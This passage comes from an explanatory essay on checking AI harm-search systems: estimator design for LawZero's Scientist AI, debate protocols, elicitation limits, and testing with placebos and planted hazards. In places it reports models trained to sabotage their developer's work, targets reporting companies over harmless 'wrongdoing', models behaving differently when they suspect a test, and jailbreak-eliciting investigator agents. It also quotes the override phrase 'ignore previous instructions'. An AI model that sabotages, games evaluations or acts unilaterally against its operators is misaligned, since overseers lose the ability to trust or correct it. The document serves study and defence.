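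A moving average of the models' weights is a promising way to make the training examples change more slowly. Paulus and colleagues let both models learn at full speed but generated the examples with smoothed copies, whose weights follow the current ones with a delay. Removing the smoothing hurt the results more than any other change in the table above. Unlike an average over a whole run, a moving average gives most weight to recent versions, which may be why the copies remain usable.

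Replaying old cases is the natural defence against cycling, because the evaluator can't forget sabotage stories that remain in its training data. Both Bukharin's and Yun's groups kept the cases they found in every round. In Bukharin's experiments, though, about 1,000 cases worked best, and adding more made the results worse, probably because the cases were too similar. For a hypothesis evaluator, plausibility labels also go out of date. H4 is fairly plausible until somebody reads the accounting program's settings, and then it is either nearly certain or ruled out. The developers have to store each case with the evidence available at the time, or the replay will teach the evaluator to ignore new evidence.

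Restarting the generator removes its habits, along with any useful skill it had acquired. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared starting points over several rounds in which reward models learned from new feedback. Returning to the original model each round was reliable but limited how far training could go, while models that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early exploitation. The main comparison in *Active Attacks* changes the target and restarts the generator at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. For a harm search, a restart seems worthwhile if the developers keep the real hazards found so far.

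None of these remedies can correct a wrong label. If the judge that labels the hypotheses shares the evaluator's mistakes, the remedies will make the evaluator learn those mistakes more reliably. Fresh labels from people or from checks of the actual system are therefore the most important remedy, and the most expensive. If the developers label only high-scoring hypotheses, they will find false alarms but miss the hazards that the evaluator scores too low.

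Labelling a random sample of the generator's hypotheses isn't enough to show whether the evaluator has learned to ignore hazards, because real hazards are rare. If 2 per cent of the hypotheses describe one, 200 labels will contain about four. An evaluator that misses half of all hazards would still have a 31 per cent chance of catching at least three of those four. Developers can learn more by taking several hundred hazards from past incidents, having somebody rewrite them in the generator's current style, and mixing them with the generator's own hypotheses. They already know the right answer for each of these, so they can measure directly how many the evaluator has learned to ignore.

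## Giving the judgement to an estimator with no stake in the outcome

Retraining an evaluator against a generator makes what it learns depend on what the generator writes. LawZero's design for the Scientist AI avoids this dependence. Fornasiere and colleagues divide the system into a generator, which may write misleading or self-serving arguments, and an estimator, which assigns the probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral. If it gives H5, the hidden script, a probability of 0.001 however persuasively the generator argues for it, the generator's bias only wastes some computing time.

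Bengio and colleagues described the technical version in July 2026, calling the estimator the Predictor and the generator the Explainer. The Predictor serves as both plausibility estimator and harm scorer, estimating how likely a statement is to be true and how likely an action is to cause harm. The Explainer learns to propose statements that help explain the matter in question and gets no reward for finding harm, so a harm-seeking generator is a harder case than the one they analyse.

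### Training the estimator

Much of what people write is false, so the Scientist AI's training data would go through a step called contextualisation, which sorts records into facts and claims. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a source made a claim at a certain time. For example, "A former employee hid a script on the servers" becomes "a forum user wrote on 3 May that a former employee hid a script on the servers", which can be true even if there is no script.

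The Predictor then has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the claim should raise the probability only if the source is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the script has a probability of 0.001 before anyone reads the forum. If such a post is ten times as likely when a script exists, the probability rises to about 0.01. If the claim comes from a harm-seeking generator that would have made it whether or not the script existed, the probability stays at 0.001. The Predictor would treat the novels about vengeful employees that make H5 such natural text for a language model as evidence about what novelists write. This would improve on a likelihood filter, but Bengio and colleagues state only what contextualisation must achieve and give no algorithm for it.

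Training minimises a loss that equals zero only when all the Predictor's answers match the posterior for a fixed prior and fixed data. Nothing in training may reward the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, a requirement called consequence invariance. Suppose the company's staff complain about every false alarm. If the developers kept whichever version of the Predictor drew the fewest complaints, they would teach it to report low risks, which consequence invariance forbids. If the agent deletes the folder and the ledgers vanish, the developers may add this fact to the data for a later training run, but only as one more observation to explain.

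Forecasts can also change what they forecast, as when a warning that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank. A predictor trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to favour forecasts that make themselves come true. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose asking only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely the event would be if the system answered 0.3. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

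Consequence invariance also has a formal version, in which swapping two futures that the prior treats alike should swap the Predictor's answers too. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number moves up or down at random, and the published forecast influences each move. A predictor whose forecasts always pushed the number towards +5 would fail the test, because it would treat +5 and −5 differently. One that pushed the number towards 0 would pass, because swapping positive and negative values leaves 0 unchanged. So the test excludes many hidden preferences but not all. It also doesn't exclude ordinary mistakes, which are enough for a harm-seeking generator to exploit.

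### Following the hidden script through the system

Suppose the generator argues for H5 in the same three statements as before: the grudge, the script and the trigger. The Predictor gives each one a probability, assuming the ones before it are true. If these are again 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, the product is 0.001. The system then averages over the cases in which the whole story S is true and those in which it isn't:

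P(harm) = P(S) × P(harm | S) + P(not S) × P(harm | not S)

Harm is certain if the story is true, and the other four hypotheses give an average harm probability of about 0.0298 if it isn't. The overall harm probability is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0298, or 0.0308, exactly what it was before the generator proposed the script. The equation holds for any S. If the probabilities are exact, a biased generator can't change the answer by choosing which hypotheses to propose.

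The probabilities of a real neural network won't fit together this neatly. If you ask it directly how likely the sabotage is, it may answer 0.05 because the story is persuasive, while its answers to the three statements still multiply to 0.001. Bengio and colleagues argue that training discourages this. A rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must break the rules of probability somewhere, and that raises the loss. They don't commit to a formula, but a simple one would be

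(log 0.05 − log 0.001)² ≈ 15.3

which is zero only when the direct answer and the product agree.

The Predictor's probabilities can be consistent and still be wrong, though. It could remove the inconsistency by lowering its direct answer to 0.001, or by raising the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.36, which multiply to 0.05. Only other evidence can show which is right, such as records of how many dismissed administrators ever sabotaged anything. Bengio and colleagues rely on such evidence because the same statements help to explain many other records, so a wrong probability here should cause a bad fit elsewhere. That is believable for grudges, because there is a lot of data about them, but less so for scripts that wait for somebody to delete a backup folder.

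### Where a biased generator can still succeed

The accuracy guarantee applies to typical questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become rare among the questions the system meets in use, assuming that training converges on the posterior for those questions. They note that some confident errors will remain, and a search can find these, just as it found the harm scorer's errors.

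Their definition of a confident error also misses moderate overestimates. An error counts only if the Predictor is nearly certain of something that the posterior leaves open. Giving H4, the yearly accounting program, a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.019 can count, because the Predictor has all but ruled it out, while giving H5 0.05 instead of 0.001 never counts, because 0.05 is not a confident answer. The convergence assumption would prevent both errors if it held, but the guarantee they derive from it does not cover the moderate overestimates that would most help a harm-seeking generator.

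Small errors can also compound along a chain. Suppose a ten-step story has a true probability of 0.01, and the Predictor is off by about 20 per cent at each step. If the errors are randomly high or low, they largely cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. If they are all high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, and the Predictor gives the story a probability of 0.06. A generator rewarded for harm will drift towards stories whose steps are all overestimated, such as ones in which every step is a stock scene from sabotage fiction.

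The training loss may do little to prevent this. With a squared penalty on the logarithm, a single error by a factor of 6.2 adds about 3.3 to the loss, whereas ten errors of 20 per cent, which compound to the same factor, add 0.33 in total. Bengio and colleagues write, about missed hazards, that a chain of reasoning can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion "for free". That may be so, but the penalty is ten times smaller when the error is spread over ten steps.

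Finally, the generator can mislead with true statements. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could make only correct claims and still suggest something false. Suppose the server records contain ten facts that each double the odds of sabotage and ten that each halve them, so that together they leave the odds unchanged. If the generator gives the Predictor only five of the facts that double the odds, the odds rise 32-fold and the probability of H5 goes from 0.001 to 0.031, although every statement is true and every calculation coherent. The developers can prevent this by letting something other than the generator choose the evidence. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to add a question to each round about which answer the claims supported when taken together.

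### Untrusted provers and obfuscated arguments

Fornasiere and colleagues compare their design to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. Finding the factors of a huge number can be practically impossible, but you can check a proposed pair by multiplying them, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by proposing wrong ones.

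This comparison is generous to the Predictor. A verifier's guarantee holds against every possible prover, with at most a small chance of error, while the Predictor's holds only for most questions. Also, no short calculation, such as multiplication, can confirm that H4 has a probability of 0.019.

AI debate is a closer parallel, because it deals with claims that nobody can check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can break a large claim into smaller ones and keep narrowing the disputed part until a person can judge it.

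When Barnes and Christiano tried this with people, they found a problem they couldn't solve. A dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. Suppose quick tests show that a huge number has factors. The dishonest debater denies it, divides the candidates into ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but they would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work on a judge, but they could construct similar arguments for all the physics problems they were studying.

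Their recipe is to pick a supporting claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong, defend it, and repeat. If ten such claims are independent, a wrong answer rests on about five false ones, and even the person who chose them doesn't know which five.

Long harm stories have the same structure. A story with thirty links, each with a probability of 0.97, has a probability of 0.40. At 0.90 per link, the probability falls to 0.04. In both cases, a reviewer who spot-checks a few links will find most of them sound. Honest arguments are also hard to judge for this reason. Barnes and Christiano report that judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a small claim to decide correctly, and think this is probably too much to ask.

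### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives them probabilities. The prover then picks one subclaim, states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down further. A person judges the last one. In each round, the prover gains and the estimator loses

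weight × direction × (outcome − estimated probability)

The direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. In every round but the last, this depends on answers drawn at random from the estimator's new probabilities. In the last round, it depends on the person's verdict. The weights grow from round to round, so an estimator that lies early loses more when the truth is revealed than it gained by lying.

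Suppose a dishonest prover breaks a claim into five parts, one of which is false, but can't identify the false one. The estimator gives each part a 0.2 probability of being false. The prover will usually pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.2. If it hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.04. The prover earns very little because it can't reliably identify where the estimator is wrong.

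Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum reward against any estimator if the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, with not much more computing power, that limits the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by how often the prover's answers are right. The second result doesn't require stability.

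An argument is stable with constant ρ if changing each subclaim with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all three of its links, ρ is 3. If it needs only a majority of three separate signs, all of which are present, ρ is 1.5. Stable arguments therefore tend to rest on several independent pieces of evidence, and a lower ρ reduces the computation the debate takes. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2³ᵠ for q subclaims per step, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each step must have few subclaims.

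Applying the protocol to a harm search is not straightforward, because it rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. This is the safe error when the prover is defending an AI system's own work, which is the use Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind. But a harm-seeking generator argues that an action is dangerous, so rejecting a true but unstable argument lets the action through. It would be safer for the agent to be the prover and argue that the deletion is harmless.

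Unlike LawZero's estimator, the one in the theorem also has a stake, since it loses whatever the prover gains. It adapts to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. If LawZero's developers finish training their estimator and then let a generator learn from its scores, the generator adapts to the estimator instead, and the theorem doesn't cover that order.

Both debaters must also know roughly the same things. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain summary of the first version, Irving says that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Barnes replies there that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She points out that one could always avoid them by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is keeping the honest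 ones.

### Does the estimator report what it knows?

Even a well-informed estimator might not report what it has learned. Getting a trained system to do so is called eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

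Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check the answers about temperature but not those about sunshine, which nobody measured. The system might learn to give its best estimate or to give whatever answer an evaluator would accept. Either behaviour would get full marks in training. For the backup folder, one Predictor might estimate whether the folder holds the only copies of the ledgers, and another whether an auditor would conclude that it does. The two Predictors agree wherever the auditor is right. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to the Scientist AI, and Ward is an author of both papers.

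Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include "this claim is true" among the statements it proposes, so the Predictor has to distinguish the claim's truth from the fact that somebody made it. A single fact can explain what many people wrote in many places, and a Predictor that gave the statement a different, hidden meaning would need a longer description and fit the related evidence less well. People can also inspect the Explainer's reasoning because it is in words, though Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may contain information that is never expressed in words.

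The theorem doesn't refute this answer, because it rules out only certainty and applies to training that is indifferent between equally capable systems. Bengio and colleagues hope that a preference for simple explanations will favour the honest system. They suggest testing whether that system really is simpler by using pairs of otherwise identical questions, one asking whether something is true and the other whether somebody said it. If auditors are nearly always right, I expect the difference in simplicity to be slight, so these tests should concentrate on cases where auditors go wrong.

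### Margins, abstention and what the safety argument leaves out

For ordinary estimation errors, Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins. If the Predictor's answers are usually within 0.005 of the posterior, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.02 should allow only actions with an estimated risk below 0.015. This protects against underestimates but makes false alarms easier to cause. With H4 ruled out, the true risk of the deletion is 0.014. A contrived story would have to raise the estimate by 0.006 to block the deletion without the margin, but by only 0.001 with the margin.

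They also recommend that the system abstain when its uncertainty is large, but note that abstaining is the cautious choice only if doing nothing is safe. The server in the example is running out of disk space, so refusing every deletion could also cause damage.

The guardrail in the 2026 paper measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), compared with giving no answer. Log-odds respond to relative changes, so a rise from one in a billion to one in a million counts as 6.9, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.031 counts as only 3.5. A delayed disaster could therefore trigger the guardrail even if its probability is accurately estimated at one in a million. The paper raises probabilities below a small limit to that limit before taking logarithms, mainly to avoid infinite values. With a limit of 0.001, the delayed disaster adds nothing to the measured harm, so the choice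 of limit also determines whether contrived stories can trigger the guardrail.

The paper's main safety theorem is about a different danger, a Predictor that enables harm through many coordinated underestimates. It bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor by multiplying the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar loss by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the result is tiny because so many errors would have to occur together. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to err in 100 exchanges with each of 100 users to enable the harm they describe. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. But the theorem doesn't cover harm from isolated honest mistakes, and a single underestimate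 is enough to allow the ledgers to be deleted.

Bengio and colleagues also leave out corrections for limited data and computing power, the full problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and adversarial questions. The last omission matters most here, because a generator rewarded for harm will steadily produce adversarial questions. They still expect contextualisation to give some protection, because an instruction hidden in a document, such as "ignore previous instructions", would reach the Predictor only as a record that somebody wrote those words.

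### The missing experiments

There seems to be no published experiment on the Scientist AI itself. LawZero's research page listed none in late November 2026, although the list was incomplete and lacked the July paper. The experiment it did list tested whether existing language models detect when somebody disturbs their internal activity. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?*.

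The plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, but a smaller experiment could come sooner. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could train an existing language model further on contextualised data with the new objective, and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. Adding a generator rewarded for harm would show how often the model still assigns contrived stories a high probability, and whether it does so more often for longer chains than for short ones.

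## Testing whether the hypotheses found are real

Until someone runs such an experiment, a company that uses a harm search has to run its own checks on the output. The checks described here work only if the company keeps their results out of the generator's reward, because otherwise the generator can learn to exploit them too.

### Harmless actions as placebos

A tester can measure the search's false alarm rate by giving it actions known to be harmless. These placebos should look like real cases. For example, the tester might choose a folder whose files all have verified copies elsewhere and show the search only the folder's name and log, as with old_backups. The tester then runs the search as usual and counts the alarms.

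Suppose the search flags 30 of 200 placebos, or 15 per cent, and 90 of 500 real actions. At the same false-alarm rate, it would flag 75 of the 500 even if none were hazardous, so the 90 flags are only 15 more than false alarms alone would produce.

Even those 15 may be chance. The standard error of the difference between the two rates, 18 and 15 per cent, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 500) ≈ 0.031

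so the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +9 percentage points. For 500 actions, that is anything from 15 fewer alarms than expected to 45 more. Extra placebos alone would not settle the matter. If the tester knew that the false-alarm rate was exactly 15 per cent, the interval would still run from −2 to +32 alarms. With ten times as many placebos and ten times as many real actions, the same percentages would give 150 extra alarms and an interval from 55 to 245, which excludes zero.

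The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the search flags harmless real actions as often as it flags placebos. If the placebos are all folder deletions and the real actions include changes to a payment system, the second assumption is doubtful. If the search actually flags 18 per cent of harmless real actions, the excess disappears, and if it flags 12 per cent, the excess doubles to 30. Testers should therefore match the placebos to the real actions by type and by the amount of evidence available.

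An alarm about a placebo is not always a mistake, either. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.02 should flag an action with a 3 per cent risk, even though 97 out of 100 such actions will turn out to be harmless. The tester therefore has to read the reasons for each alarm. Caution is appropriate if the reason is a hypothesis like H4 (the yearly accounting program) with a stated plausibility of 0.019, but something is wrong if the reason is H5 (the hidden script) at 0.05.

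Anthropic found something similar in 2025 with Petri, its open-source tool for testing AI models. An auditor model invents a situation and plays the people and software in it, the target model acts in that situation, and a judge model scores what the target did. In some tests, the target worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in its files. Some targets tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than any consistent concern about harm. A hypothesis generator could easily follow familiar stories in the same way.

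### Planted hazards

Placebos can't measure how many hazards the search misses, so we can't work out from the 15 extra alarms how many of the 500 actions are hazardous. The number is about 18 if the search flags every hazard and about 43 if it flags only half of them.

Testers can measure this share by planting hazards. On a copy of the company's servers, they install a program that reads the company's ledgers from a backup folder once a year. Then, without mentioning the program to the search, they propose deleting the folder. The search passes if it identifies the program or something close to it. If it instead blocks the deletion because of a hypothetical vengeful employee, it is right only by luck, and the tester should count a miss.

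A search that finds all 30 planted hazards could still be missing up to 9.5 per cent of hazards of that kind, at 95 per cent confidence. It could also be missing every hazard of a kind that nobody planted.

Together, the two tests measure how much a flag raises the odds of a real hazard. If the search flags 80 per cent of planted hazards and 15 per cent of placebos, a flag multiplies those odds by 0.80 / 0.15, or 5.3. If one action in a hundred is hazardous, a flagged action has about a 5 per cent chance of being hazardous.

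Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used both kinds of test case, though theirs were whole AI models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman, who didn't know which model was which, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. The chance of doing that by tossing a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

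Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but that evidence was lost when Petri combined them. Two transcripts with the maximum score of 1 raise the average of 2,100 transcripts by less than 0.001. A summary of thousands of hypotheses could omit H4 in the same way, so somebody should read the highest-scoring ones in full.

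The harmless models were useful for checking whether the graders raised false alarms. A grader that looked for any subtle flaw that might indicate sabotage found such flaws in the harmless models too, while a grader that looked for unmistakable sabotage found none in them. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result provides little evidence about hazards that are hard to see.

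### Examining a single hypothesis

Placebos and planted hazards measure the search as a whole. To check a single hypothesis, a tester can start by giving its text, without the original scores, to a second harm scorer that the generator never trained against. An ensemble used during training won't work, because the generator has already learned to satisfy it. The second scorer may still share errors with the first. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), a study of checklist-based rewards, the judge was Qwen3-8B during training and Qwen3-32B in the final evaluation. The two models belong to the same family and received the same prompt, so a phrase that misleads one may well mislead the other.

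A stricter scorer also makes mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that a hardened set of code tests rejected some correct programs. Similarly, a second scorer could wrongly reject H4 because it lacks accounting knowledge. When two scorers disagree, a person should read the hypothesis before anyone discards it.

The tester can also rewrite the hypothesis in flat language and score it again, which takes little extra work. If the harm score of H1, the harmless explanation, drops from 0.5 to 0.001 when "gone for good" becomes "deleted", the wording produced the score. A small drop is weaker evidence. *Reward Auditor* (2025) examined 26 reward models and found that they often became less confident when an answer was reworded without changing its meaning. The tester therefore needs to know how much rewriting changes the scores of ordinary hypotheses.

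Plausibility needs a separate check, preferably by a method that doesn't use the story. Suppose the plausibility estimator gives H5 a probability of 0.05, and the tester finds a count showing that 3 out of 6,000 departing administrators left a destructive script behind (the numbers are invented). Four administrators have left this company, so the probability that one of them left a script is about 4 × 3 / 6,000, or 0.002. Even if deleting a backup folder would set off half of all such scripts, the probability of H5 would be 0.001, a fiftieth of the estimator's figure. The weak point of this method is the choice of comparison group. It also fails if the count comes from the same unreliable reports that were used to train the estimator.

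A generator that tries many explanations will find some that fit by accident. If it tries 1,000 independent explanations, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting the log by coincidence, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will fit. Using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to confirm it is called circular analysis. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues took explicit measures against it in *Propensity Inference*, their study of which circumstances make language models act without permission. To avoid it in a harm search, the tester can hide part of the log from the generator and check whether the hypothesis also fits the hidden part.

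### Removing the harm clause

Another check is to remove the clause of a hypothesis that predicts harm and see whether the rest explains the evidence as well as before. Without its script, H5 is only the claim that somebody used to work at the company, and it fits the log exactly as well. The script therefore explains nothing in the log, and neither would any other delayed disaster.

H4 claims both that the accounting program reads its ledgers from the folder and that no other copy of them exists. The first claim helps explain the log. Without the second, H4 would fit the log just as well but lose nearly all of its harm. The log therefore doesn't support the second claim, which needs separate evidence.

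A clause that fails this test can still be true. A real hidden script would fail it, and so would most hazards that have not yet left any trace. Failing the test means that the clause's probability comes entirely from the prior, so only a base rate can support it.

Anthropic ran a comparable test on the whistleblowing scenarios in Petri, removing one element at a time and running the models again. Removing the wrongdoing lowered the whistleblowing scores, but generally by less than removing the model's freedom to act on its own. Someone who had read only the original transcripts would probably have attributed more of the whistleblowing to the wrongdoing.

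### An observation that separates the rivals

The check most likely to show whether a hypothesis is true is to look for something that would be expected if it were true but not otherwise. The generator names the observation, and a separate model estimates how probable it is under each rival hypothesis. Someone looks for it only after those estimates are made, because it is easy to explain a fact after seeing it.

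For H4 there is an almost free test. The log shows that something last opened the folder eleven months ago. If H4 is true, that was the accounting program's previous run, so the date should fall at the end of December. Suppose the plausibility estimator considered the length of the gap but not the date, and the tester now finds that the last opening was on 31 December. Under the other hypotheses it could have fallen in any month, so a December date had a probability of about 1/12. The date favours H4 by 12 to 1:

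P(H4 | date) = 0.019 × 12 / (0.019 × 12 + 0.981) ≈ 0.19

The average harm probability rises from 0.031 to about 0.18. A date in June would have nearly ruled out H4 and lowered the average to 0.014.

A hypothesis about a delayed disaster fails this check because the disaster is the only observation that could confirm it. But a hypothesis about a real hazard that leaves no trace beforehand fails too. The generator could also propose an observation that is likely under every hypothesis and present it as confirmation, so another model should estimate how likely the observation is under each one.

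### Investigator agents and the propensity bound

Automated auditing of language models has to deal with the same problem of telling real findings from artefacts. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models called investigator agents to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in a target model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained theirs to maximise

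average log p(y | x) + β₁ × H(G) − β₂ × H(G, p)

Here x is the prompt, y is the desired response, and p and G are the probabilities assigned by the target model and the investigator. H(G) is the entropy of the prompts, which rises with their variety. H(G, p) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the prompts are natural text, as measured by the probability the target model assigns them. If both weights are 1, the best investigator generates each prompt with its posterior probability given the response. This is like sampling hypotheses by their joint score, except that naturalness is again used as a proxy for plausibility.

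Preference training, which favours the prompt in each pair that makes the response more likely, often taught the investigator to write "repeat after me" followed by the response. Such a prompt elicits the response but reveals almost nothing about the target. Li and colleagues therefore trained further investigators, penalising each one for prompts that earlier ones would have written. On a set of 50 harmful requests, the first investigator and the combined investigators both succeeded 98 per cent of the time, while the entropy rose from 0.30 to 2.08.

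Some artefacts remained. The investigator could earn its reward by getting the target to begin with an agreeable phrase and then write nothing harmful, so the researchers added a judge to the reward. They measured success with a different grader, which they note sometimes counts failures as successes. In a test for false beliefs, the target and the judge were the same model. One published example is a prompt written as the diary of somebody bitten by a vampire. The target continued the story, and the researchers presented the continuation as a hallucination about whether vampire bites turn people into vampires, though a reader would call it fiction.

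Rare behaviours cause a further difficulty, because an investigator that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes its solution, the propensity bound. A second model, the proposal model, produces the behaviour much more readily than the target does. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains, the investigator's reward for a response y from the proposal model has two parts, a score for the behaviour and a correction for how likely the target is to give that response:

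reward = S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

where q is the proposal model's probability. If S is the logarithm of a score between 0 and 1, the average reward can't exceed the logarithm of the target's true average score, because the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average.

Suppose the target has ten harmful responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 0.0001, so it misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts on average. If the proposal model always writes the same one, the reward is log 0.0001, and the bound is 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate. If it writes all ten equally often, the reward is log 0.0001 − log 0.1, and the bound equals the true rate of 0.001. A new prompt that doubles the target's probabilities raises the reward by 0.69, even if nobody has seen the target misbehave.

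According to a summary on *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, agents trained this way found that open models sometimes encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. A high value of the bound shows that the target gets high scores, provided that the judge's scores are right, but a low value may mean only that the proposal model was poor. Likewise, a correct joint score sets a minimum for the total risk, even if the generator has missed other hypotheses. Transluce can read p(y | x) directly from the target, whereas nobody can look up the plausibility of H4.

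### Realism checks in Petri

Petri's auditor can invent situations that no real user would create, which is much like ignoring plausibility. The target may notice the test and behave better than usual. Fortune (2025) reported that in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested, especially when the scenario was strange.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, which checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and sends it back for rewriting if it seems too implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions the auditor uses to build its scenarios. On Claude models, the classifier alone lowered the rate at which targets mentioned being tested by a median of 37.2 per cent, the new instructions alone by 21.7 per cent, and both together by 47.3 per cent. These figures cover only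 suspicions that the models stated.

A drawback of the greater realism was that several models took fewer surprising actions of their own. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that some targets had probably missed the temptations, which now came later and among more mundane material. The filter also can't remove everything that looks odd, because some scenarios need an unusual element, such as access to secret files, to test anything. A plausibility filter on hypotheses has the same problem with H4, which is worth reading because of its one unusual element. In the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter is off by default. If the user switches it on, the default minimum realism score is 0.6.

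*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge model one Petri transcript and one real transcript and asking which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick Petri's half the time. In tests of whether a model cheats on programming tasks, the judge picked Petri's transcript 4.6 per cent of the time. When the auditor could use real code, tools and instructions, the figure rose to 32.8 per cent. The judge then cited overly clean material less often, but cited inconsistencies in the simulated tools slightly more often. The more realistic tests did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated.

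Real materials helped much less when the scenario was alarming. In a test where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never picked Petri's transcript as the real one, even with these materials. A more detailed scenario raised that rate to 15.0 per cent, and adding the materials raised it only to 19.3 per cent. The judge also doubted real conversations if they were harmful, and it sometimes confidently labelled ordinary programming sessions as tests.

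This bias would be serious in a harm search, because a plausibility estimator that has learned to treat alarming situations as fake will reject real hazards. Testers can check for it by giving the estimator descriptions of real accidents that include only what people knew beforehand, along with harmless explanations that turned out to be correct in similar cases. If the estimator consistently rates the accidents too low, changing the plausibility threshold won't fix the bias.

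### Asking experts

People who know the company's systems can also rate plausibility, and Bowman's success with the saboteurs suggests that they notice things an automated summary leaves out. But experts can judge a detailed story more probable than the same story without the details, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did. It helps to have them rate the claim alone before they see the details, and to mix the generator's hypotheses with true explanations from past incidents so that the experts can't tell which is which.

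High agreement between experts and a model may be very weak evidence that their ratings are right. If each rejects 90 per cent of the hypotheses, they will agree 82 per cent of the time even if their judgements are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 85 per cent is then a sixth of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. They may also agree because they make the same mistake, so the tester should compare both sets of ratings with what later checks find. The hypotheses on which they disagree most are good candidates for those checks.

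### What to report about one hypothesis

The person who has to approve or refuse the deletion needs something short. A published report by one of Anthropic's auditing agents includes a list of follow-up tests, such as whether the same fabricated material affects other language models. A list like that is more useful if it starts with the cheapest test that could change the decision. For H4, the report might look like this:

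| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Something last opened the folder on 31 December, when the year-end accounting program runs. Under the other hypotheses, a December date had a probability of about 1/12. |
| Estimated odds | About 1 in 50 before anyone considered the date, and about 1 in 5 afterwards. |
| Path to harm | The agent deletes the folder, the program finds no ledgers at its next run, and a technician fails to recover them (probability 0.9). |
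| Weightiest assumption | No other copy of the ledgers exists. Nothing in the log supports this. |
| Cheapest test | Compare the list of files in the folder with the index of the new backup system. |

The report should give the odds alongside the search's record on placebos and planted hazards, because odds of 1 in 5 mean little if the system assigns the same odds to every folder. It should also state who or what estimated the odds, and whether the generator trained against that estimator.

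The test in the last row is better than checking the accounting program's settings, which could rule out only H4. If the new system holds a good copy of every file, H3 (the skipped archives) is false as well, and the average harm probability falls to about 0.006, below the 0.02 threshold. If any file is missing, the company can copy it before deleting the folder.
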